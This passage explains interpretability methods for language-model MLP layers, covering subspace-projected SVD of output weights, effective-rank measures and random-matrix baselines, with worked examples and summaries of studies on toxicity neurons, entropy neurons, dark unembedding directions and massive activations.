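2. Compute $B = Q^{\top} W_{\text{out}}$. It has $k$ rows and $m$ columns, and its $i$-th column gives the coordinates of neuron $i$'s write inside the subspace.
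3. Take the SVD of this smaller matrix, $B = \sum_i s_i\, a_i v_i^{\top}$.
4. Map each $a_i$, which has only $k$ entries, back to the residual stream with $u_i = Q a_i$.

The projected matrix is then

$$P W_{\text{out}} = Q Q^{\top} W_{\text{out}} = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Multiplying by $Q$ preserves lengths and angles, so the $u_i$ are still orthogonal unit vectors and the sum is an SVD. The trigger directions still have $m$ entries, and $s_i\,(v_i \cdot h)$ is the amount the layer adds along $u_i$ on a given input. The part of $W_{\text{out}}\,h$ inside the subspace is exactly $P W_{\text{out}}\,h$, so the decomposition captures that part in full. Projection never raises a singular value, so $s_i$ is at most the $i$-th singular value of $W_{\text{out}}$.

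With $k = d$, the procedure returns the SVD of the whole matrix. With $k = 1$, $Q$ is a single unit vector $q$, and $B$ is a row containing $w_i \cdot q$ for each neuron $i$. The write direction is then $q$, up to sign, and the trigger direction is $B$ scaled to unit length. In models that normalise the MLP's output, such as Gemma 2, $\text{diag}(1+\gamma)\,W_{\text{out}}$ replaces $W_{\text{out}}$ throughout.

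### A worked example

Take a layer with three neurons that writes to a three-dimensional stream:

$$W_{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The neurons write $(4,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$ per unit of activation. The top write direction of the whole matrix is the first axis, which holds 16 of the 19 units of energy. Projecting onto the other two axes removes the first neuron's contribution and leaves the other two neurons' contributions unchanged.

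| Subspace | Singular values | Energy | Share of total | $k/d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stream | 4, 1.618, 0.618 | 19 | 100% | 100% |
| Last two axes | 1.618, 0.618 | 3 | 15.8% | 66.7% |
| Second axis | 1.414 | 2 | 10.5% | 33.3% |

After projection onto the last two axes, the first term holds 2.618 of the 3 units of projected energy, or 87 percent. Its write direction is about $(0, 0.85, 0.53)$ and its trigger direction about $(0, 0.53, 0.85)$. This pair is also the second term of the whole-matrix SVD, because no neuron in the example writes both on the first axis and on another axis. This match is a special case, since projecting onto the second axis alone gives the trigger direction $(0,1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, which is not in the whole-matrix SVD.

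The second axis holds 2/19 of the energy, well below the 1/3 that a random axis would hold on average. The layer's write along this axis can still matter, because a later component that reads only the second axis is unaffected by the much larger write on the first.

### Where the directions come from

When the behaviour is a choice between two tokens, a natural $q$ is the logit-difference direction, which is the difference between the tokens' unembedding rows with the final normalisation's gains folded in. The entries of $q^{\top}W_{\text{out}}$ then give each neuron's direct effect on the logit difference, up to the normalisation's scale. Like a token list, these values are most reliable for layers near the end of the model.

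The vector $q$ can be the weight vector of a probe, which is a linear classifier trained on residual streams, for example to separate toxic from harmless text. It can also be the average stream on one class of inputs minus the average on the other. These two vectors can point in quite different directions, because under the standard linear discriminant the weight vector equals the mean difference multiplied by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix. Both methods require labelled examples, and both pick up anything else that differs between the classes. Assefa and Cho (2026) chose a mean difference in *Hidden Commitment* because they wanted to add the direction back into the stream as well as classify with it.

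**The unembedding's leading singular directions.** Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, build a "prediction" projector from the 50 residual stream directions that the unembedding amplifies most. This requires no labels or particular pair of tokens, but it does bring in token frequency, at least in some models. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, reports that one singular value of LLaMA 2's unembedding is far larger than the rest, and that its direction tracks how common a token is.

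The chosen subspace can be the one a later attention head reads from. The head multiplies the residual stream by its query, key and value matrices, each of which responds to at most $d_{\text{head}}$ directions. In GPT-2 small, orthonormalising the rows of one of these matrices gives a basis of $k = 64$ directions, or 8.3 percent of the stream's 768 dimensions.

An analyst with a hypothesis about a particular head can project onto a single direction. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that switch heads off. Heads often place nearly all their attention on the first token of a text. In a replica of GPT-2 medium, the vector that the median head copies from that token is 19.4 times shorter than its average for other tokens, so a head that attends only there adds almost nothing. If $k_{\text{BOS}}$ is the head's key vector for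 the first token, writing along $W_Q^{\top} k_{\text{BOS}}$ at a later position raises that position's attention to the first token. Gurnee and colleagues scored every neuron by the dot product of this vector with the neuron's column of the output matrix, scaled to unit length. They then removed one high-scoring layer-4 neuron's contribution from the input of a layer-5 head. When the neuron had been active, removing it reduced the head's attention to the first token and increased the size of the head's output.

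### Rank at most $k$ by construction

Projecting the output matrix onto a $k$-dimensional subspace caps its rank at $k$, so low rank after projection is not evidence about the model. If an analyst chooses five directions, the projected matrix will have rank five or less even if the weights are random.

How the energy is distributed within the $k$ directions can be evidence, depending on the size of the matrix. The first term always holds at least $1/k$ of the projected energy, which is 50 percent in the worked example. In a 2 by 3 matrix of independent Gaussian entries, it holds 83 percent on average and exceeds the example's 87 percent in about 44 percent of draws, so 87 percent is weak evidence in a matrix that small. It would be remarkable in a Gaussian matrix with two rows and 3,072 columns, the width of GPT-2 small's MLP, where the average is only 51 percent. Real columns have unequal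 lengths and correlate with one another, so a better control keeps the trained $W_{\text{out}}$ and draws many random choices of $Q$.

The amount of energy inside the subspace can also be evidence. Averaged over all orientations, a random $k$-dimensional projector equals $k/d$ times the identity, so a random subspace holds an expected share of exactly $k/d$ for any matrix. Ruscio and Thompson divide the observed share by this baseline:

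$$\text{RSF} = \frac{\|P W\|^2 / \|W\|^2}{k/d},$$

where $\|W\|^2$ is the energy. They apply the ratio, which they call the relative subspace fraction, mainly to changes in weights during training. They also warn against reading too much into it. With $k = 50$ and $d = 4{,}096$, a ratio of 2 means that the subspace holds 2.4 percent of the energy, so they describe a matrix as "enriched" in a subspace rather than as lying in it.

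The share of energy in a random subspace can differ greatly from its expected value. In the worked example, one strong direction dominates the matrix, so the share varies widely among random directions, and about 16 percent of them hold less than the second axis does. An analyst should therefore report where the observed share falls among the shares for many random subspaces, as well as its ratio to $k/d$. Energy does not depend on which hidden activations occur in practice, which is a reason to also weight the matrix by real activations.

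A subspace that holds a small share of the energy can still have a large causal effect. To test for one, the analyst removes $P W_{\text{out}}\,h$ from the layer's output, or replaces it with its value on another input, and compares the change in behaviour with the effect of doing the same in random subspaces of equal dimension. Patching a subspace can give misleading results even when behaviour changes as predicted.

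### Writes onto a source-choice direction

*Hidden Commitment* is a detailed example with $k = 1$. Assefa and Cho gave Qwen3.5-0.8B, a 24-layer model, questions with two documents that supported incompatible answers. The model often answered from one document without mentioning the conflict. They wanted to know whether the residual stream encoded which document the answer would follow, and which neurons wrote that information.

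To find the direction, they averaged the input to layer 13 over the tokens that state the answer, then subtracted the mean for answers taken from document 1 from the mean for answers taken from document 2. They measured separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen document-2 case scores higher than a randomly chosen document-1 case (0.5 is chance). On held-out questions, projection onto the direction reached an AUROC of 0.9945. When they swapped the order of the documents, the sign of the projection depended on which document the answer came from, not on which had originally come first or which was true.

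They selected the neurons separately, without using this direction. Each neuron $j$ received a score for its share of the layer's write,

$$\frac{|h_j|\,\|w_j\|}{\|W_{\text{out}}\,h\|},$$

and a sparse classifier learned to predict the answer's source from the scores. About 156 neurons, mostly in layers 11 to 14, recurred across five splits of the data. For the selected neurons in layers before 13, Assefa and Cho then computed the actual write along the direction, $\sum_j h_j\,(w_j \cdot q)$. This quantity separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of 0.934 on 592 held-out rows, and the two group means differed by 0.0365.

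For comparison, 100 random sets of neurons with the same number per layer had an average AUROC of 0.536. Two of them matched or beat the AUROC of 0.934, but none matched the difference in means. In Gemma 3 1B, a set of 56 neurons reached 0.974 on 240 rows, while 20 random sets averaged 0.546.

Layer 13's input is the sum of the token's embedding and every earlier write, so the gap between the two groups along this direction is the sum of the gaps that earlier components contribute. Some of those components therefore had to write along it. The selected neurons contribute more than random sets of neurons from the same layers, but the difference may not come only from where the neurons point. Assefa and Cho chose the 156 neurons for activations that predict the answer, and did not require this of the random sets. A control that kept the selected neurons and replaced $q$ with random directions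 would separate the effect of the neurons' directions from that of their activations.

The causal evidence concerns the direction rather than the neurons. In 200 test runs, 51.5 percent of baseline answers came from document 2. Adding a multiple of the direction to the residual stream raised that share to 74.7 percent among runs with a clear answer, and subtracting the same multiple lowered it to 32.2 percent. A random direction left it between 51.0 and 52.3 percent. When Assefa and Cho subtracted or rescaled a direction built from the sparse neurons, behaviour stayed close to the baseline. They therefore treat the neuron scores as a way to locate candidates. The evidence that these neurons determine the model's choice of source remains correlational.

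The timing analysis also suggests that the choice begins before the selected neurons signal it. In 30 examples, a preference between the first tokens of the two answers typically appeared around layer 4 or 5, but the signal from the selected neurons appeared only around layer 11.

### Selecting columns before decomposing

A variant of the method selects neurons instead of projecting onto a subspace of the residual stream. The analyst keeps a chosen set of columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ and takes the SVD of the smaller matrix. Unlike projection, which keeps only part of every neuron's output vector, this variant keeps the full vectors of the selected neurons, so the left singular vectors can point outside the subspace that motivated the selection.

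Lee, Bai and colleagues used this variant to study toxic language in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained a toxicity probe on the last-layer residual stream of GPT-2 medium, using about 560,000 labelled comments, and it reached 94 percent accuracy. They then took the 128 columns with the highest cosine similarity to the probe from across all 24 MLP layers. They stacked these as the rows of a 128 by 1,024 matrix, so the right singular vectors are the write directions. The top tokens were mostly insults and profanity for the first direction, and mostly sexual terms for the second and third.

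They then subtracted a multiple of one vector at a time from the residual stream at the last layer while the model continued 1,199 prompts known to elicit toxic text. They chose the multiples so that each vector raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by a similar amount.

| Vector subtracted | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
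| Toxicity probe | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| Most similar single column | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| First singular direction | 0.268 | 23.48 |

The first singular direction suppressed toxicity better than a single neuron's column but slightly worse than the probe that had selected the columns. The SVD split toxicity into readable themes but did not yield a better direction for suppressing it.

The method again partly determines the result, because selecting columns by their similarity to the probe pushes the leading direction toward the probe. If every selected column has unit length and a cosine of at least $c$ with the probe, the first singular term must hold at least $c^2$ of the energy, because the probe direction alone holds that much. Even if all 98,304 columns in the model pointed in random directions, the 128 most similar to a given probe would have an average cosine of about 0.10 with it. Repeating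 the selection with random vectors in place of the probe would show how much of the resemblance between the leading direction and the probe comes from the selection.

Lee and colleagues used the toxic columns to explain direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 and reduced the activations of the toxic neurons, but it hardly changed the columns. Every parameter they compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its value before DPO. They concluded that DPO leaves the model able to produce toxic text but shifts the residual stream so that it no longer triggers these neurons.

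Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of the effect these neurons account for. They took each model before DPO and set the activations of the 256 most probe-aligned neurons to their post-DPO averages. This reproduced 23.9 percent of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 medium, 16.5 percent in Mistral-7B, 3.1 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5 percent in Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. After DPO, between 52 and 58 percent of neurons wrote less along the probe direction and the others wrote more, for a net reduction.

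Yang and colleagues took the neurons whose output along the toxicity direction fell after DPO and sorted them into four groups by the signs of their alignment and activation. Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 medium and Mistral-7B, and slightly less in the other two models. The patch can exceed DPO because it leaves out the neurons that moved in the opposite direction.

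The lower percentages suggest a weakness in selecting neurons by their cosine similarity to the probe direction $q$. Neuron $i$ contributes $h_i\,(w_i \cdot q)$ along $q$, which depends on its activation $h_i$ and the length of its column $w_i$ as well as the angle between $w_i$ and $q$. Many weakly aligned neurons can together contribute more than a few well-aligned ones. Projecting the whole matrix onto $q$ keeps all of these contributions.

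### Entropy neurons

The choice of $Q$ can also hide a neuron entirely. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of their GPT-2 medium replica whose column was the 15th longest in the model, but whose effects had the smallest variance across the logits of any neuron. This was puzzling because training penalises large weights and a last-layer neuron can act only through the logits. When they fixed the neuron at higher activations, the model's predictions became less confident, but the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They called it an entropy neuron, after the entropy of the output distribution, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over tokens.

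The final normalisation explains this effect. Suppose the stream has length 3 and lies entirely in directions that affect the logits. A neuron then adds a vector of length 4 in a perpendicular direction that the unembedding maps to almost zero. The stream's length becomes 5, so the normalisation's divisor grows by a factor of 5/3 and every logit shrinks to 60 percent of its former value. With only two candidate tokens, a logit difference of 2 would fall to 1.2 and the leading token's probability would drop from 88 to 77 percent, but the order of the tokens would stay the same. If the stream already has a component in such a direction, a neuron that writes the opposite vector shortens the stream and makes the prediction more confident. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron of this kind in the previous layer, whose output column has a cosine of −0.886 with the entropy neuron's.

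Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, confirmed the mechanism by replacing each neuron's activation with its average and recording the change in the model's loss, once with the normalisation scale free to change and once with it frozen. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 random last-layer neurons in GPT-2 small, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. For some of these six, the effect with a frozen scale was only a small fraction of the total. An analysis that holds the normalisation fixed, as calculations of direct effects on the logits usually do, would miss most of what these neurons do.

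An SVD of the unembedding shows where they write. In GPT-2 small, the singular values drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th of 768, which leaves about a dozen directions that barely affect the logits. Stolfo and colleagues call this an effective null space. With $Q$ spanning the bottom $k$ directions, they computed

$$\rho_i = \frac{\|Q^{\top} w_i\|}{\|w_i\|}$$

for each neuron. This is a ratio of lengths, so its baseline is about $\sqrt{k/d}$ rather than $k/d$, or 0.125 for $k = 12$. All six entropy neurons write almost exclusively inside the null space, and across the last layer the neurons with the highest $\rho$ act most strongly through the normalisation. The same pattern appeared in LLaMA 2 7B with $k = 40$, and broadly in Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B.

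Later papers narrow this interpretation. Base models and their post-trained versions are known to differ in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares their entropy neurons and finds that the two sets overlap heavily and have similar weight statistics, so the neurons could not account for the difference. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines directions learned by sparse autoencoders, which approximate activations as combinations of a few learned vectors. Several of these directions lie near the unembedding's null space, and one pair correlated strongly with the output's entropy, but others in the same subspace behaved differently. Writing to the null space is therefore not enough evidence that a component regulates confidence.

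### Spectral bands of the unembedding

A few months before Stolfo and colleagues published their analysis, Cancedda examined the whole spectrum of the unembedding to extend the logit lens, which uses the unembedding to translate intermediate residual streams into tokens. He sorted the unembedding's singular directions by singular value and divided them into 20 bands, each covering 5 percent of the stream's dimensions. He called the band with the smallest singular values dark because it barely affects the logit lens's output. To measure how strongly an MLP layer can write along each unembedding direction $r_i$, he computed $\|r_i^{\top} W_{\text{out}}\|$. Some layers, including the first MLP of LLaMA 2 13B, have large weights at the dark end of the spectrum.

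He then filtered each MLP's output in turn, keeping the strongest bands and removing the rest. In the 13B model, layers 0 and 3 were far more sensitive to this than the others. For layer 3, the loss on 405 web texts stayed high until the filter also kept the dark band.

Cancedda traced the effect mainly to the first token, although he had expected dark signals to carry long-range information without disturbing the next prediction. Layer 3 writes a very long and almost entirely dark vector at that position, and later heads attend to it when there is nothing useful to copy. This is the attention sink used by the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues describe. The last few layers erase the vector. The sharp rise in loss disappeared when he swapped dark components between different texts but left the identical first token intact, and it returned when he filtered only the first token. Removing a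 quarter of the stream's dimensions after layer 12 while preserving the dark band raised the loss modestly, from 2.47 to 2.74.

He concluded that the dark subspace's main function is to support attention sinks. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) tested what it does after the first token. They left that token untouched and exchanged the bottom 5 percent of directions at later positions, over four consecutive layers. As a control, they exchanged enough directions from the middle of the spectrum to cause the same rise in loss on ordinary text. Qwen3-8B can normally repeat a string of random tokens almost perfectly. Exchanging the dark directions, starting anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20, reduced its accuracy nearly to zero, while the control left it largely intact.

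They also tested questions where the supplied passage contradicts a well-known fact, shuffling the dark components among positions within each text. In Qwen3-8B, shuffling in layers 20 to 23 lowered the share of cases favouring the passage's answer from 88 to 22 percent, while the control lowered it only to 81 percent. Recall of facts without a passage hardly changed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share fell less, from 83 to 65 percent. Kuleshova and colleagues also found that most exchanges of dark components raised the average loss on ordinary text only slightly. This fits Cancedda's results, because average loss is a poor measure of a function that matters mainly when the answer depends on the context. But the intervention alters the whole residual stream, so it does not show which MLP layers or heads wrote the information.

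The dark band also affects predictions directly. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) replaced the bottom-band component of the final stream with its average in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, and compared this change with random changes of equal length. The bottom-band changes moved the logits less but altered the predicted distribution and the loss several times as much on average. Xu held the normalisation's scale fixed in this test, so the effect does not come from the mechanism behind entropy neurons.

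The discrepancy arises because the size of a logit change treats all tokens equally, while the prediction depends on a few plausible ones. Let $V$ be the vocabulary size, $\delta_t$ the change in token $t$'s logit and $p_t$ its probability. Xu writes both quantities as sums over pairs of tokens:

$$D = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{s<t} (\delta_s - \delta_t)^2, \qquad 2F = \sum_{s<t} p_s\,p_t\,(\delta_s - \delta_t)^2.$$

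$D$ is the squared distance that the logits move, ignoring any shift common to all tokens, and $F$ approximates how much the predicted distribution changes when the logits move only slightly. Suppose two tokens each have probability one half, and the first token's logit rises by 0.1 while the second's falls by 0.1. Then $D$ is 0.02 and $F$ is 0.005. If both tokens were very unlikely, $D$ would still be 0.02, but $F$ would be close to zero. Xu found that the bottom band accounts for a large share of the difference between the model's top candidate tokens.

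The effect varied considerably across documents. Per unit of $D$, the bottom band had more effect than random changes in 83 to 93 percent of documents, but its total effect was larger in only 47 to 68 percent, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss. The result still weakens the case for using the unembedding's leading directions as a default $Q$, because that choice selects directions by how far they move all the logits and discards the band where small writes can decide between the most probable tokens.

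## How low the rank is, and by which measure

Projecting $W_{\text{out}}$ onto a few directions gives a low-rank matrix whatever the weights are. Whether $W_{\text{out}}$ is low-rank before projection depends on the model, and "low-rank" can mean at least three things here. The matrix may have only a few large singular values. The layer's outputs on real text may stay close to a low-dimensional subspace, even if the weights allow outputs outside it. Or later layers may depend on only a small part of the layer's output. None of these implies the others, and each requires different evidence.

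### Algebraic rank

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, plotted the 100 smallest singular values of the MLP weights in all 12 layers of GPT-2 small. The vast majority were well above zero, and they concluded that the input and output matrices both have full rank. They also argued heuristically that, because training data is complex, optimisation is unlikely to discard directions that the layer could use.

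Because $W_{\text{out}}$ has rank 768, it can in principle write any vector $y$ to the residual stream. The hidden activations $W_{\text{out}}^{+}\,y$ would produce $y$, where $W_{\text{out}}^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, but there may be no text that produces those activations. The matrix has 3,072 columns, so its null space has 2,304 dimensions, and changing the hidden activations within that space doesn't affect what it writes.

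A full-rank matrix can still be approximately low-rank. Bini, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Functional Subspaces for Neural Network Compression*, state that the singular values of pretrained transformer weights decay slowly, so that plain truncation severely damages a model. They give this as background to their compression method, not as a new measurement. How slow the decay is depends on the measure used to summarize the singular values as a single number.

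### Three measures of effective rank

**Stable rank** is the energy divided by the largest squared singular value, $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$. It equals the algebraic rank when all the nonzero singular values are equal, and falls towards 1 as the largest one grows relative to the others.

**Entropy-based effective rank** treats the shares of energy as probabilities. With $p_i = \sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$, it is

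$$r_{\text{ent}} = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Some researchers use $\sigma_i$ in place of $\sigma_i^2$ when computing the shares, which gives a higher value.

**The energy-at-$k$ curve** gives the share of energy in the $k$ largest terms, $\sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$, for each $k$. Analysts often summarize it by the smallest $k$ at which the share reaches a threshold such as 90 percent.

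A matrix with singular values 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 has a total energy of 8 and a largest squared singular value of 4, so its stable rank is 2. The largest singular value accounts for half the energy and each of the others for an eighth, which gives an effective rank of exactly 4. Using shares of the unsquared singular values instead would give about 4.8. Cumulative energy is 50 percent at $k=1$ and 87.5 percent at $k=4$, so reaching 90 percent takes all five directions.

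| Singular values | Stable rank | Entropy-based rank | Directions for 90% of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1,024 values falling as $1/\sqrt{i}$ | 7.5 | about 182 | about 480 |

Which of two matrices has the lower rank can depend on the measure. The first matrix in the table has a lower stable rank than the second but a higher rank by the other two measures. The third row is an idealised power law, the general shape that Millidge and Black described for GPT-2's MLP matrices. An analyst could accurately report its rank as 7.5 or 480, depending on the measure.

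Stable rank is the least robust of the three measures because it depends heavily on $\sigma_1$. In GPT-2, a low stable rank could reflect only the token-frequency direction and give no information about the other thousand directions. Publishing the whole curve avoids this problem.

### The spectrum of a matrix that has learned nothing

A rank measure needs a baseline, and the Marchenko–Pastur law for random matrices supplies one. If a large matrix has $d$ rows, $m \ge d$ columns and independent entries with mean zero and variance $s^2$, the density of its singular values is

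$$p(\sigma) = \frac{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2-\sigma^2)(\sigma^2-\sigma_-^2)}}{\pi s^2 d\,\sigma}, \qquad \sigma_{\pm} = s\,(\sqrt{m} \pm \sqrt{d}),$$

and it is zero outside the two edges $\sigma_-$ and $\sigma_+$. When $m = 4d$, the upper edge is three times the lower one.

The law also gives baselines for the rank measures. A random 1,024 by 4,096 matrix, the shape of $W_{\text{out}}$ in GPT-2 medium, has a stable rank of about 455, an entropy-based rank of about 904, and 90 percent of its energy in about 780 directions. A stable rank of 455 in a trained matrix of this shape is therefore not evidence that fewer than half of its directions matter.

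Networks start from random weights, so their spectra initially follow the Marchenko–Pastur law closely. Singular values outside the law's edges after training are evidence of learned structure. Having all singular values within the edges is weaker evidence that the weights lack learned structure, because training can rotate singular directions without changing any singular value.

The test can mistake noise for outliers at the lower edge of the spectrum. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow) fits the law using each matrix's own variance, partly because regularisation had shrunk some of the Llama matrices. A few very large singular values raise that variance and push both predicted edges up. If they hold 20 percent of the energy, the noise-like remainder has edges about 11 percent lower than the fitted ones, so some of its values will fall below the fitted lower edge even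 though training did not move them there. An apparent outlier at the bottom of the spectrum therefore needs support from other evidence.

### Learned structure at both ends of the spectrum

Staats and colleagues looked for that support in the activations. For each weight matrix, they computed the covariance of its inputs over ordinary text, found that covariance's eigenvectors $f_j$, and scored each right singular vector $v_k$ by its best match among them, $\max_j\,(v_k \cdot f_j)$. For $W_{\text{out}}$, the inputs are the hidden activations $h$, so the score measures how closely a trigger direction aligns with a direction in which $h$ varies. In 768 dimensions, a random vector's best match would be little more than 0.1, while outlying directions in one BERT input matrix scored above 0.5.

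In block 10 of Pythia-410M, the output matrix had some singular values above the range predicted by the law and others below it. The trigger directions with the largest and smallest singular values overlapped more with the activation eigenvectors than those in the middle did. The directions with large singular values had begun to align with the eigenvectors after 1,000 training steps, while those with the smallest gained significant overlap only late in pretraining.

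This pattern does not hold for every output matrix in the study. In block 15 of Pythia, the small-singular-value directions of $W_{\text{out}}$ showed no overlap, much as in block 10 earlier in training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the output matrix of block 10 had no outliers at the small end and minimal overlap, but in block 5 the directions with the smallest singular values overlapped. Staats and colleagues suspect that placing $W_{\text{out}}$ after a gated unit makes some of its weights redundant.

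Because $W_{\text{out}}$ is not square, a small singular value can reflect something the model learned. In a random matrix four times as wide as it is tall, all the singular values start well above zero, so a value below the lower edge of that initial range means that training shrank that direction relative to the others. In a square random matrix, many singular values start near zero, so a small one is little evidence of learning.

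### Removing bands of singular values

To test whether these directions affect behaviour, Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix into ten equal groups, each covering about 102 of the 1,024 directions. They then set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type and measured the rise in perplexity on book text. Removing the largest tenth of the singular values from the output matrices raised perplexity greatly. In both the output and input matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a group from the middle of the spectrum.

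Based on energy alone, we would expect the opposite. In a random matrix of this shape, the largest tenth of the directions holds about 19 percent of the energy and the smallest tenth about 3 percent. One possible explanation is that a direction with a small $\sigma_i$ can still produce a large write if $v_i \cdot h$ is often large. The overlap score cannot confirm this because it measures whether a trigger direction matches an eigenvector of the activations, not how much variance that eigenvector carries.

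In Pythia's output matrices, importance falls and then rises as the singular value decreases. The usual practice of keeping the top $k$ directions assumes that importance only falls, so it discards the smallest directions first, even though they matter more than some larger ones. An analyst who reads only the first 30 or 50 directions of a layer will also miss whatever the last ones do. The experiment changed all 24 layers at once and measured average perplexity, so it does not show which layers or behaviours depend on the smallest directions.

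The effect of removing small singular values may also depend on fine-tuning. Some earlier researchers had found these values essential, while others had reported better performance without them. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on yes-or-no questions and removed the smallest tenth of the singular values from every matrix except the embeddings. Removing them before fine-tuning kept the final accuracy within the variation between random seeds, but removing them afterwards sharply reduced it. They infer that much of what the model learns during fine-tuning is stored in the directions with small singular values, and that removing these from an aligned model could undo some of the alignment, though they did not test alignment directly.

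Other networks tolerate heavy truncation. An ablation in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) applied truncated SVD to both weight matrices of every MLP block in an MLP-Mixer, an image classifier without attention. Dropping the smaller half of the singular values had a negligible effect on ImageNet accuracy. Image classification may require less of these weights than next-token prediction does.

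### Weighting the matrix by real activations

Hidden activations on real text are sparse, correlated with one another and rarely centred on zero. The SVD of $W_{\text{out}}$ does not depend on these statistics, but a decomposition of the layer's outputs on that text does.

Suppose an analyst replaces $W_{\text{out}}$ with a simpler matrix $W'$ and wants the layer's writes to change as little as possible on average. Let $C = \mathbb{E}[h h^{\top}]$ be the second-moment matrix of the hidden activations, with $m$ rows and $m$ columns. The mean squared error in the write is

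$$\mathbb{E}\,\|(W_{\text{out}} - W')\,h\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\big[(W_{\text{out}} - W')\,C\,(W_{\text{out}} - W')^{\top}\big] = \|(W_{\text{out}} - W')\,C^{1/2}\|^2,$$

where $C^{1/2}$ is the symmetric square root of $C$ and the last expression is an energy. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best $W'$ of rank $k$ comes from truncating the SVD of $W_{\text{out}}\,C^{1/2}$. If $\tilde{U}_k$ contains its top $k$ left singular vectors, the answer is

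$$W' = \tilde{U}_k \tilde{U}_k^{\top}\, W_{\text{out}}.$$

This is the projection method of the previous section, with the subspace determined by the data. The squared singular value $\tilde{\sigma}_i^2$ is the mean squared amount that the layer writes along $\tilde{u}_i$.

A small example shows how much the weighting can change. Let the layer have two neurons with columns $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$:

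$$W_{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its top write direction is about $(0.85, 0.53)$, which holds 87 percent of the energy. Now suppose the first neuron's activation has a mean square of 1, the second's has a mean square of 0.01, and the product of the two averages zero. Then

$$C^{1/2} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{out}}\,C^{1/2} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

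The top write direction is now about $(1, 0.01)$ and holds 99 percent of the energy. Although the weights allow two write directions, the layer writes almost entirely in this one on this data.

The weighted write directions are the eigenvectors of $W_{\text{out}}\,C\,W_{\text{out}}^{\top}$, the second-moment matrix of the writes. Principal component analysis of the layer's outputs, without subtracting the mean, therefore finds them without forming the much larger matrix $C$. Bini and colleagues use a Cholesky factor $S$, with $SS^{\top} = C$, instead of the symmetric square root. The write directions and their strengths stay the same because $W_{\text{out}}S(W_{\text{out}}S)^{\top} = W_{\text{out}}\,C\,W_{\text{out}}^{\top}$.

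The mean of $h$ needs separate treatment because it can add to the rank without carrying information about the text. If both neurons in the example always had an activation of 1, the layer would write $(2, 1)$ at every position. The weighted matrix would have rank 1, but a fixed bias could replace the write. Using the covariance of $h$ instead of $C$ removes such constant writes. $C$ is appropriate for reproducing the layer's output, and the covariance for finding what that output conveys about the text.

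### Massive activations

A handful of tokens can make the outputs of an early MLP layer look almost rank-one. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes residual stream coordinates that become very large within a single early layer. In LLaMA2-7B, this happens in layer 2, and the values stay nearly constant until layer 30. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) repeats the usual definition, under which a model has massive activations if the largest magnitude in its hidden states exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. Massive activations appear mostly at the first token and at delimiters such as full stops. The long first-token vector that Cancedda studied in LLaMA 2 13B is an example.

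These vectors also point in nearly the same direction. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, collected every residual stream vector with a norm above 500 from LLaMA2-7B on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The average angle between two of them was 3.1 degrees. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes the same consistency across inputs and later layers in Qwen3-4B.

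Such vectors distort any measure of the rank of the writes. If one token in a 1,000-token text receives a write 100 times as long as every other write, it contributes 91 percent of the total squared length (the energy), so the first singular term holds at least 91 percent of the energy. Subtracting the mean hardly helps, because the long write occurs at only one position and the mean is small compared with it.

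Measurements of the residual stream confirm the size of the effect. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports an ablation of the first MLP layer's write to the beginning-of-text token in LLaMA3 8B. With the write in place, the entropy of the matrix of residual vectors fell to 0.02 bits (an effective rank of about 1.01). With the write removed, the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits (an effective rank of 1.3 to 1.4). This is a reason to compute spectra both with and without the affected tokens.

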